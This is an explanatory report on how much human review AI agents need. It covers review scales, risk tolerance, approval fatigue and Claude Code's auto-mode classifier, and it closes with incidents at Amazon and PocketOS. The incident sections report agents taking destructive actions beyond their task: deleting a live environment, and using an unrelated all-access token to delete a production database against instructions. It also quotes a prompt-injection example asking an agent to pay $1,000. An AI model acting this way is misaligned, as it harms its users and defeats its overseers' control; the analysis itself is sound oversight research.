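# How Much Human Review an AI Agent Needs: Setting the Level by Use Case and Risk Tolerance

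## What it means to set a level of human review

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts through software or equipment, not only through text. Organisations use agents to change computer code, renew prescriptions, move money and answer customers. Each organisation has to set a level of human review, which is how much of an agent's work a person checks and whether the check comes before, during or after an action. A high level takes staff time and slows the work, while a low one lets more of the agent's mistakes reach customers, patients or live systems. Checking everything is rarely practical. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations deploying agents, rules out continuous oversight of every workflow once agents work at scale.

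### From answering to acting

A shop's chatbot can explain to a customer how refunds work. If the explanation is wrong, the customer is misinformed, but the shop's accounts don't change. Now suppose the shop turns the chatbot into an agent by connecting the same language model (the program, trained on text, that writes the answers) to the shop's order records and payment system. A customer writes that a pair of boots arrived with a torn seam. The agent looks up the order, checks the date against the returns policy, asks for a photograph, calculates the refund, instructs the payment system and closes the case. A mistake at any step before the payment can now cause the shop to pay the wrong amount or issue a refund it doesn't owe.

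In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) say a model becomes a consequential agent when the surrounding system lets its output change something outside it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also requires the model to control the course of the work, choosing the next step and recognising when the job is complete, so OpenAI does not count a simple chatbot as an agent.

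IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the range of actions it can take, from its "autonomy", its freedom to choose among them. The shop could limit the refund agent to paying back the original card, and never more than the purchase price. These limits prevent some of the worst mistakes without adding reviewers, and they are usually worth setting before deciding who should approve what.

### Five levels for one refund agent

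At the strictest level, a clerk decides every case and the agent only advises. The agent provides the order history, the relevant policy clause and a suggested amount, and the clerk makes the payment. At a somewhat looser level, the agent prepares the payment and the clerk approves it. The two levels look alike on a workflow diagram, but only the first requires the clerk to form a view of the case instead of simply agreeing with the agent's.

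The shop may instead require approval for only some refunds, say those above £100 or those to customers with many earlier claims, and let the agent pay the rest. Or it may let the agent pay every refund while a supervisor watches a live display and can stop the agent. At the loosest level, an employee checks fifty closed cases once a week to see whether the agent handled them correctly, and nobody watches it live.

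People often describe such arrangements by where the human stands relative to a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human over the loop, a person sets the goals and limits and reviews overall results rather than single actions. The weekly sample is an example of the third kind. The employee opens individual cases, but she does so to judge the agent's record, and the money has already gone.

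The "loop" terms have no settled usage. *Not all humans in the loop are equal*, a chiefmartec newsletter article, separates people "before the loop", who write the policies, from people "after the loop", who audit the outcomes. "Over the loop" covers both groups and differs from "out of the loop", which in debates about autonomous weapons describes a system that operates without any human action.

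### Published scales

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator directs the work, and the agent acts only on request or after approval. A collaborator shares the planning and tasks with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

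| Review of the refund agent | Position of the human | User's role on the 2025 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk decides, agent advises | In the loop | Operator |
| Clerk approves every refund | In the loop | Operator |
| Clerk approves only some refunds | In the loop for those; on or over it for the rest | Approver |
| Supervisor watches and can stop the agent | On the loop | Observer |
| Employee checks samples afterwards | Over the loop | Observer |

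The fit is only approximate. A supervisor who can block one doubtful refund and leave the others running has more control than an observer, who can only shut off the whole agent. Collaborator and consultant have no row because they describe how a person and an agent divide the work. For example, a clerk might calm an angry customer while the agent traces the parcel, but that arrangement doesn't determine who checks the payment.

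Such scales go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied how people and computers could share the remote control of undersea vehicles and described ten levels of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the line from those levels through later human-factors research and the levels of driving automation to the five roles for AI agents.

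The scales rest on different views of where autonomy comes from. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several of them, including one by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become available as AI grows more capable. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a less capable one can run alone on a narrow, simple task. Their view is more useful for setting review levels, because an organisation buys the agent's ability from a supplier but decides for itself what the agent may do without asking. Ability still matters to that decision because it affects how often the agent makes mistakes.

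### The features of a use case

Five features of a use case affect the level of human review. The most obvious is how much harm an error could do. IMDA contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings. For refunds, the amount of a single refund is only part of the harm, because an agent can repeat a mistake quickly. If it misreads one clause of the returns policy, it may apply the misreading to every similar claim until somebody notices.

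Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply someone can undo an action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it, a distinction that approval procedures tend to blur. A manager's signature does not make a payment any easier to recover. The shop can, however, choose a more reversible action, such as issuing store credit, which it can cancel until the customer spends it, or holding each payment for a day before releasing it.

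That day helps only if someone notices the error in time. A customer whose claim the agent wrongly refused will probably complain at once. One who received £80 too much has less reason to report it, and the mistake may surface in the monthly accounts or not at all. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a related property, verifiability, which is how easy a result is to check. Software can check results that are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs. If a result is hard to verify, the person delegating needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight.

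It also matters who bears the loss from an error. The shop loses money when the agent grants an undeserved refund, but a wrongful refusal falls on the customer, who never chose to have an agent handle her claim. Zhu and Cai therefore distinguish affected people from those who delegate the work, and argue that affected people need their own ways to learn about a decision, contest it and obtain a remedy.

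How often the agent errs depends on the task as well as the model. IMDA's list of factors that raise the likelihood of harm includes complex tasks, freedom to choose every step, and exposure to outside data. The refund agent's job exposes it to outside data, since it reads messages from strangers. OpenAI gives the example of a message that tells an agent to ignore its instructions and pay $1,000 into the sender's account.

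Because these features vary from one action to the next, a single agent can work under several levels of review. IMDA describes the case of Dayos, an enterprise software company that scored each type of internal IT request on the severity of a mistake, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resets passwords without an engineer, and a reviewer audits some of those cases afterwards. The agent may diagnose a failed connection between systems, but an engineer must approve the repair. It does not handle security changes.

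### Risk appetite and risk tolerance

The features describe a risk, but a firm must still decide how much of it to accept. Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to take to pursue its aims. Risk tolerance is the limit, for one activity, beyond which it will not accept loss or error. The shop's directors express their risk appetite when they decide to accept losing some money to undeserved refunds rather than keep honest customers waiting, but to take no such risk with card details. They set a risk tolerance when they put a written limit of £3,000 a month on wrongly paid refunds.

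The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk appetite and risk tolerance in its standard ISO 31073, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces. Risk appetite is how much risk, and what type, an organisation is "willing to pursue or retain". Risk tolerance is the readiness of an organisation, or of another interested party, "to bear the residual risk in order to achieve its objectives". Residual risk is the risk that remains after the organisation has acted to reduce or otherwise treat it.

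ISO defines risk tolerance as a readiness to bear risk, without stating a limit. Fraunhofer's *Risk Tolerance* collects other official definitions, some of which do include one. US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, defines tolerance as thresholds of acceptable risk in each operational category. This narrower sense suits agents better because it gives a manager a figure to compare with last month's wrong refunds.

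For example, two shoe shops of the same size might buy the same refund agent and receive similar claims. In either shop, the agent would wrongly pay out about £2,000 a month if staff only checked samples, and about £400 if a clerk approved every refund above £50. The first shop has ample reserves, competes on instant refunds and tolerates losses of £3,000 a month. The second has thin margins and a bank loan, and its limit is £500 a month. The first can therefore keep checking samples, while the second needs a clerk to approve refunds above £50. Both have judged the software correctly, but they differ in how much they can afford to lose and what they hope to gain from speed. A full calculation would also count the clerks' wages.

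A shop may accept losing £2,000 of its own money, but that gives it no right to accept as readily that it wrongly withholds £2,000 from customers. It would do better to set a separate, tighter limit for wrongful refusals. The law may also restrict how much risk it can accept, and ISO acknowledges in a note to its definition of risk tolerance that legal requirements can influence tolerance.

### What review can catch

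Human review protects people only to the extent that reviewers notice what is wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer stops. If ten of the day's proposed refunds are wrong and the clerk stops six, the catch rate is 60 per cent. Review capacity is the number of cases that the available reviewers can check properly in a given time. A clerk who needs three minutes per case can check twenty an hour, so if sixty arrive each hour, either the queue grows or the checks get shorter. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, addresses both by having teams set aside time for checking and record how often reviewers accept faulty work.

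Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. IMDA links this bias to a system's good track record, according to Computer Weekly. The two have different causes, so a rested reviewer can still trust the agent too much on the first case of the morning.

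Requiring a person to approve every refund may protect the shop less than requiring approval for a well-chosen few. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes how reviewing hundreds of low-risk recommendations turns into routine clicking, while having a person there reassures everyone that somebody has dealt with the risk. Screen design also contributes if approval takes one click and rejection requires a written justification, because a clerk with a long queue then has a reason to approve.

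When only a few cases need a person's approval, there must be a reliable way to identify them. An agent escalates a case when it hands it to a person because a rule or its own uncertainty requires it. OpenAI recommends escalation after repeated failures and before high-risk actions, such as large refunds. The payment system can easily enforce a rule about amounts. The agent's own judgment of what is important is a weaker trigger, and Feng and colleagues list the reliability of that judgment as an open question. For one open-source agent, IMDA advises enforcing approval through system controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or lose track of a written instruction.

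Few organisations need to keep the level of review they start with. Graduated autonomy means loosening human review in steps as an agent's record shows it is reliable. The shop might at first require human approval for every refund, then only for those above £50, then only for those above £100. But pressure to save time pushes only towards less review, so *HAIF* makes returning to closer review an ordinary operational decision that carries no stigma.

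Each step also changes somebody's job. Workforce preparation covers training, job redesign and clear responsibilities for the people who use, supervise or take over from agents. A clerk who used to judge one claim at a time now has to find a pattern of errors in fifty closed cases and take over the difficult claims that the agent hands back. She needs training for the new task and enough continued practice at judging individual claims to recognise a bad refund.

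## Coding agents: from approving every command to automatic checks

Claude Code is an AI coding agent made by Anthropic. A programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug in a payment page, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs tests and prepares the new code for colleagues to review. It does much of this through shell commands, which are typed instructions for controlling a computer. These commands can do anything from listing the files in a folder to deleting a database.

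Until 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. That post, published in March, introduced "auto mode", in which a classifier (a second AI model that sorts actions into safe and risky) allows or blocks the agent's actions, and the user sees few prompts. Auto mode became the default on several plans on 14 August, and Anthropic defended the change with data on how well people had been reviewing the agent's actions.

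### How users handled the prompts

Users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97 per cent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) treats this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful reviewer should approve 97, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands. The steps users took to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. By June, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed anything written in a general programming language such as Python, which in practice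 is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. So for many users, a default of asking about every command led to almost no review.

Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and the same users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests. Some of those rejections have nothing to do with safety, because users also reject plans to ask for better ones, so the 39 per cent does not measure how often they catch unsafe plans. It does suggest that they read plans closely enough to disagree with them. A plan describes a whole piece of work in plain language, whereas permission prompts require dozens or hundreds of small decisions a day, often while the user is doing something else.

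### When auto mode blocks and when it asks

Each action in auto mode passes through a fixed order of checks, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out in detail. Leaving aside some exceptions, the order is this:

1. Rules written by the user or the organisation apply first. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and an "allow" rule lets the action run. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let risky commands skip the later checks.
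2. The agent may read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, except for certain protected files. Programmers can inspect and undo these edits through the project's version history.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. The user sees a notification and can approve another attempt.
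5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the agent returns to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt.

In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions and releases most of the harmless ones. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision.

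By default, the classifier blocks many actions, including releasing to live services, mass deletion in cloud storage, granting access rights, and merging code that no human has approved. Most of these are hard to undo or affect other people. A user can lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but the message must name the action and what makes it dangerous, and it normally covers only one action. Sending code or secrets to an outside party falls into a stricter category that the classifier should never approve. To run such a command, the user must leave auto mode or run it personally.

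Users can also set limits in conversation, such as by telling the agent to wait for their review before it releases anything. The classifier enforces these limits, but they can disappear when the program condenses a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always apply. IMDA likewise prefers system controls to written instructions.

A few actions still go straight to the user, including the first attempt to read files outside the project folder and the use of any tool for which the organisation requires approval. In the command-line version, when the agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, the program asks the user and refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes.

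In *Claude Code*, a developer's blog post, Alders (2026) describes a 1 July release that let the agent carry on if its user had not answered a question within about 60 seconds. A version released soon after made waiting the default again, according to its release notes (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*). An unanswered question may only mean that the user is away, so an organisation that relies on approvals needs to know what its agent does when no answer comes.

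When a script starts the agent, there may be nobody to approve its actions. In the March design, Anthropic ended such a run once the number of blocked actions reached the limit. The current version blocks the action and lets the agent continue with the rest of the task.

### The rollout and the changes since October

Anthropic released auto mode in stages, starting in March with a trial on the Team plan, where an administrator had to approve it first (Help Net Security, *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*). Individual subscribers on the Pro plan gained access in May (Anthropic, *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). Customers who use the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud could opt in from June. On 14 August, Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that auto mode had become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By early October, the default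 covered interactive sessions on every plan and cloud provider. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow within a week on the same three plans.

The changes since then mostly concern actions that nobody has properly checked. Anthropic's (2026) change list for Claude Code records on 30 October that users can no longer approve a blocked action from the list of recent blocks unless they can read it in full. On 6 November, Anthropic stopped some installations from falling back on the program's built-in classifier when Anthropic's server cannot check an action. The program now asks the user or refuses. oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026) describes a 4 December release that makes scripted runs end with an error when auto mode cannot check an action, so whoever runs the script can see the failure.

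One change reduced human review instead. On 9 November, Claude Code in auto mode stopped asking the user before switching on add-ons that the agent writes for Claude Code itself. An organisation that approved auto mode in October is therefore running a somewhat different system in December and has a reason to read the change list.

### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code as they gained experience with it. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for users with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work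 before the agent stops), compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent. Newcomers approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but other explanations fit the same figures. Anthropic points out that its default pushed every newcomer towards approving actions, and that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up early.

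In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent, they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. These users were clearly paying attention, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions they stopped. Users also need enough time to interrupt. They can halt an agent that is rewriting the wrong file, but a deletion may finish before they have read the command.

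The agent also provides a check when it stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic called these stops an important kind of oversight. But auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions depend on them. Users who switch to auto mode may therefore lose some of the agent's questions as well as the permission prompts.

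Anthropic concluded from this research that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in this position, since it also reports that users of auto mode on its business plans complete about 25 per cent more code changes. It also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test before release. People may gain less from giving up step-by-step approval in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

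### The study of 1,053 testers

For its August announcement, Anthropic measured catch rates directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the real one in a permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

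The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

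If a command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, the two would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6 per cent. That is six more than the classifier alone would have stopped, because the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it let through.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, stopping about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, which fits the broader argument that oversight wears down the overseer. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the command's timing was random. If hasty testers got through more prompts, some of the drop may be due to their haste rather than fatigue.

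The artificial setting is a more serious weakness. The testers had no code of their own to lose and no colleagues who would suffer from a mistake, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer working on her employer's systems. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The size of both effects is unknown, but people with something at stake would have to catch dangerous commands about six and a half times as often as the testers did to match the classifier. Some careful programmers may do so, but it is hard to believe that most do, given how many real users had switched off their prompts.

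A catch rate also does not measure false alarms. A reviewer who rejected everything would score 100 per cent but be useless. In Anthropic's earlier tests, in March, the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff, so it had not achieved its results by blocking indiscriminately.

The 89 per cent applies to clearly dangerous commands, and the classifier has done less well on subtler ones. The March tests included 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed nine of them, or 17 per cent. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. An attentive user has an advantage in such cases because she knows what she meant.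 For example, she might ask the agent to tidy up a piece of work without meaning that it could overwrite the shared history.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that tested it on deliberately difficult cases. The miss rate on those cases fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo withheld some cases from Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from fitting known examples. No outside group has checked the comparison with human reviewers in this way. Anthropic built the classifier, commissioned the study and stood to gain from the result. A repeat by an independent group, with programmers working on their own projects, would carry more weight.

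### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the ten-point severity scale, a seven meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested.

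Unlike those in the tester study, these sessions involved real projects, but they were not a random sample. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the rates across all sessions could be quite different. Suppose users ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. The reported percentages would then mean about six harmful sessions under manual approval and seven under auto mode. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates needed to compare the two modes across all sessions.

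Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in those months. If people tend to approve commands by hand when they work on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents however well people review the commands. At least some users do this. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode whenever he works on production infrastructure.

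Even a fair comparison would leave it uncertain why auto mode did better. A session under manual approval may still include commands that nobody saw, because the user had earlier written a broad rule allowing them. Auto mode suspends those rules, which may by itself explain some of its advantage. The flagged sessions give no sign that auto mode made things worse, but the ratio of more than two to one makes the evidence in its favor look much stronger than it is.

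### Where people still review

Despite these weaknesses, the evidence is fairly strong that asking a programmer to approve every routine command protects very little. The evidence against carefully reviewing a few important decisions is far weaker, since none of Anthropic's studies tested that. In March the company said that a person who already checks every action carefully might be less safe after switching to auto mode. In August it claimed that auto mode is at least as safe as the average user clicking through prompts. The two statements are compatible because they compare the classifier with different reviewers.

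In practice, review has moved to the beginning and end of a task. Users review the plan before the agent starts, and colleagues review the finished code before it is merged into the main version. At Adobe, agents in auto mode update pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the completed changes. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three proposed changes waiting for him. This kind of review suits code because a change can wait until somebody has read it, but it comes too late for a command that has already altered a live system.

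Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, where agents have already done damage at Amazon and PocketOS. For such work, the Gusto engineer in Vorwerck checks each of the agent's commands by hand, weighing the time he would save by skipping this against how catastrophic a mistake could be. He makes these checks in sessions of about twenty minutes, which probably helps him stay attentive.

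Other customers keep human approval for messages. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when the agent comments on a colleague's code, he reads the comments before they go out. A manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Few of these messages could cause a disaster, but they can't be undone once someone has read them. In its February research, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The estimate is rough because an AI model made it from limited context. If it is even approximately right, people could review every irreversible action and still see very few prompts.

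### Why business customers could choose their own default

In August, auto mode became the default for individuals and small teams but stayed optional for Enterprise customers and those who use Claude Code through a cloud provider. Anthropic said this was to give administrators time to review the change. A supplier can measure how often its classifier errs across many users, but a customer's risk tolerance depends on facts the supplier doesn't know: which databases would be ruinous to lose, what the customer has promised its own clients, and how much loss it can absorb.

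The classifier also lacks some of this information. At first it treats only the project folder and the code repositories already linked to it as trusted, and everything else as external. Administrators can specify which other repositories, services and internet domains belong to the company. Until they do, the classifier may block routine work, and it may fail to detect that a harmless-looking location holds sensitive data.

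The optional period has ended, but companies can still set a default for all their staff or turn auto mode off. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. Garner Health instead made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Its platform manager told Vorwerck that the company is confident in this because it has fairly standard workflows and keeps records of what its agents do. He said it would be very dangerous to let everyone build their own workflows without such records.

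## Amazon and PocketOS: what changed after agents damaged live systems

An agent's mistake on production infrastructure can reach customers before anyone reviews the work. This happened at Amazon in December 2025 and at PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. Between those incidents, Amazon's online shop had a run of outages, at least one of which involved an AI tool. Amazon responded mainly by adding reviewers, while Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's database, gave its customers two days to undo a deletion.

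### The Cost Explorer interruption

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing business, and its Cost Explorer tool shows customers what they are spending. Nobody disputes that Cost Explorer went down in mid-December 2025 in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions, in mainland China, while engineers were using Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent.

The Financial Times published a fuller account, summarised by GeekWire, that cited four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", roughly the servers and settings on which the service ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and that the outcome was entirely foreseeable.

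Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. In a cloud system, an engineer works under a role, a set of permissions that an agent working for her can also use. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless the user configures it otherwise. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, and said no customer had contacted it about the problem.

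These accounts are largely compatible. The role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro chose to do so. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary program with the same role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have tried to fix the problem by deleting the whole environment. Amazon also doesn't say whether the engineer approved the deletion or had switched off the approval prompts, so it's unclear whether human review failed or never took place.

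The sharper dispute is about which part of Amazon a second incident affected. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had been involved in at least two recent disruptions. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Its spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Before the incidents, the AI tools had an operator's permissions and no such review, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. It is also unclear whether the peer approves only the access or each change. If the peer approves only the access, one decision may cover hundreds of later commands. Approving each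 change would give closer control but take far more of the peer's time.

### The shop outages of March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week. NDTV repeats figures for two outages from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon recorded about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. A six-hour outage on 5 March prevented shoppers from checking out or seeing prices, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders.

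According to the documents, Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, partly caused the 2 March outage, and the much larger outage on 5 March resulted from a change that someone released without following the formal documentation and approval process.

Amazon acknowledges that one of the incidents involved an AI tool but says none involved AI-written code. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't date this incident, but it fits the documents' description of 2 March. The company says the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have.

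The Financial Times also saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon's statement covers only about a week of outages, so it does not settle whether the reference was correct.

The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes, citing an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shop's underlying systems. Amazon told Rogelberg (*‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026) that it had introduced no such requirement.

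The documents seen by Business Insider describe a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change to these systems, record it in an internal approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports the reset alongside Amazon's denial of the senior sign-off rule. The reset is consistent with that denial because it applied to changes to particular systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

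That is a better basis for a rule. A requirement that covered only AI-assisted changes might have missed the engineer who read an AI tool's advice and then acted on it himself. By Amazon's account, it would also have missed the 5 March outage. Amazon has kept this approach in its guidance for software engineers, which it revised in October to stress outcomes over the choice of tools (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*).

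A second reviewer would not necessarily have prevented either outage. In the wiki case, a person already stood between the AI tool and the live system. A colleague who consulted the same outdated page would probably have agreed with him, though one who knew the system well might have spotted the error. On 5 March, somebody released the change without going through the existing approval process. Adding another approver would have made no difference unless the software also blocked unapproved changes.

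### How PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes.

According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch: the login details it was using did not match what the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. The deletion required an API token, which works like a password for programs that send commands to Railway. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

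Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent used it to send a single deletion command. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in the staging and production environments. Railway's API, the interface through which programs control its service, accepted the token and immediately deleted the production volume. Railway kept the volume's routine backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too. The whole episode took nine seconds, and the newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

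When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This reply is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. Railway confirms that the agent found the token and sent the command, so the sequence of events does not depend on the agent's explanation.

Crane says his project rules and Cursor's instructions both told the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked. A similar instruction had failed in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although the user had told it not to proceed without human approval. In both cases, the agent had access to the live database regardless of its instructions.

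Watching the agent did not help either. Crane told Aquino that he was at his computer during the deletion and began to wonder what was wrong when he received texts about systems going down.

### Why the recovery took two days

Crane alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. When customers arrived to collect their cars on Saturday, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

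Railway still had a copy of the data because it keeps off-site backups for disasters such as fires and hardware failures, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's command had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that his team restored the data on the Sunday, 30 minutes after he and Crane connected (Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

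The restoration took half an hour, but PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days. An organisation that relies on being able to undo an action needs to know in advance that a copy of the data exists, who can restore it and how to reach that person at a weekend.

### Railway's 48-hour delay

Railway already had a safeguard that would have let Crane recover the volume himself. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, but older code behind the API skipped the wait.

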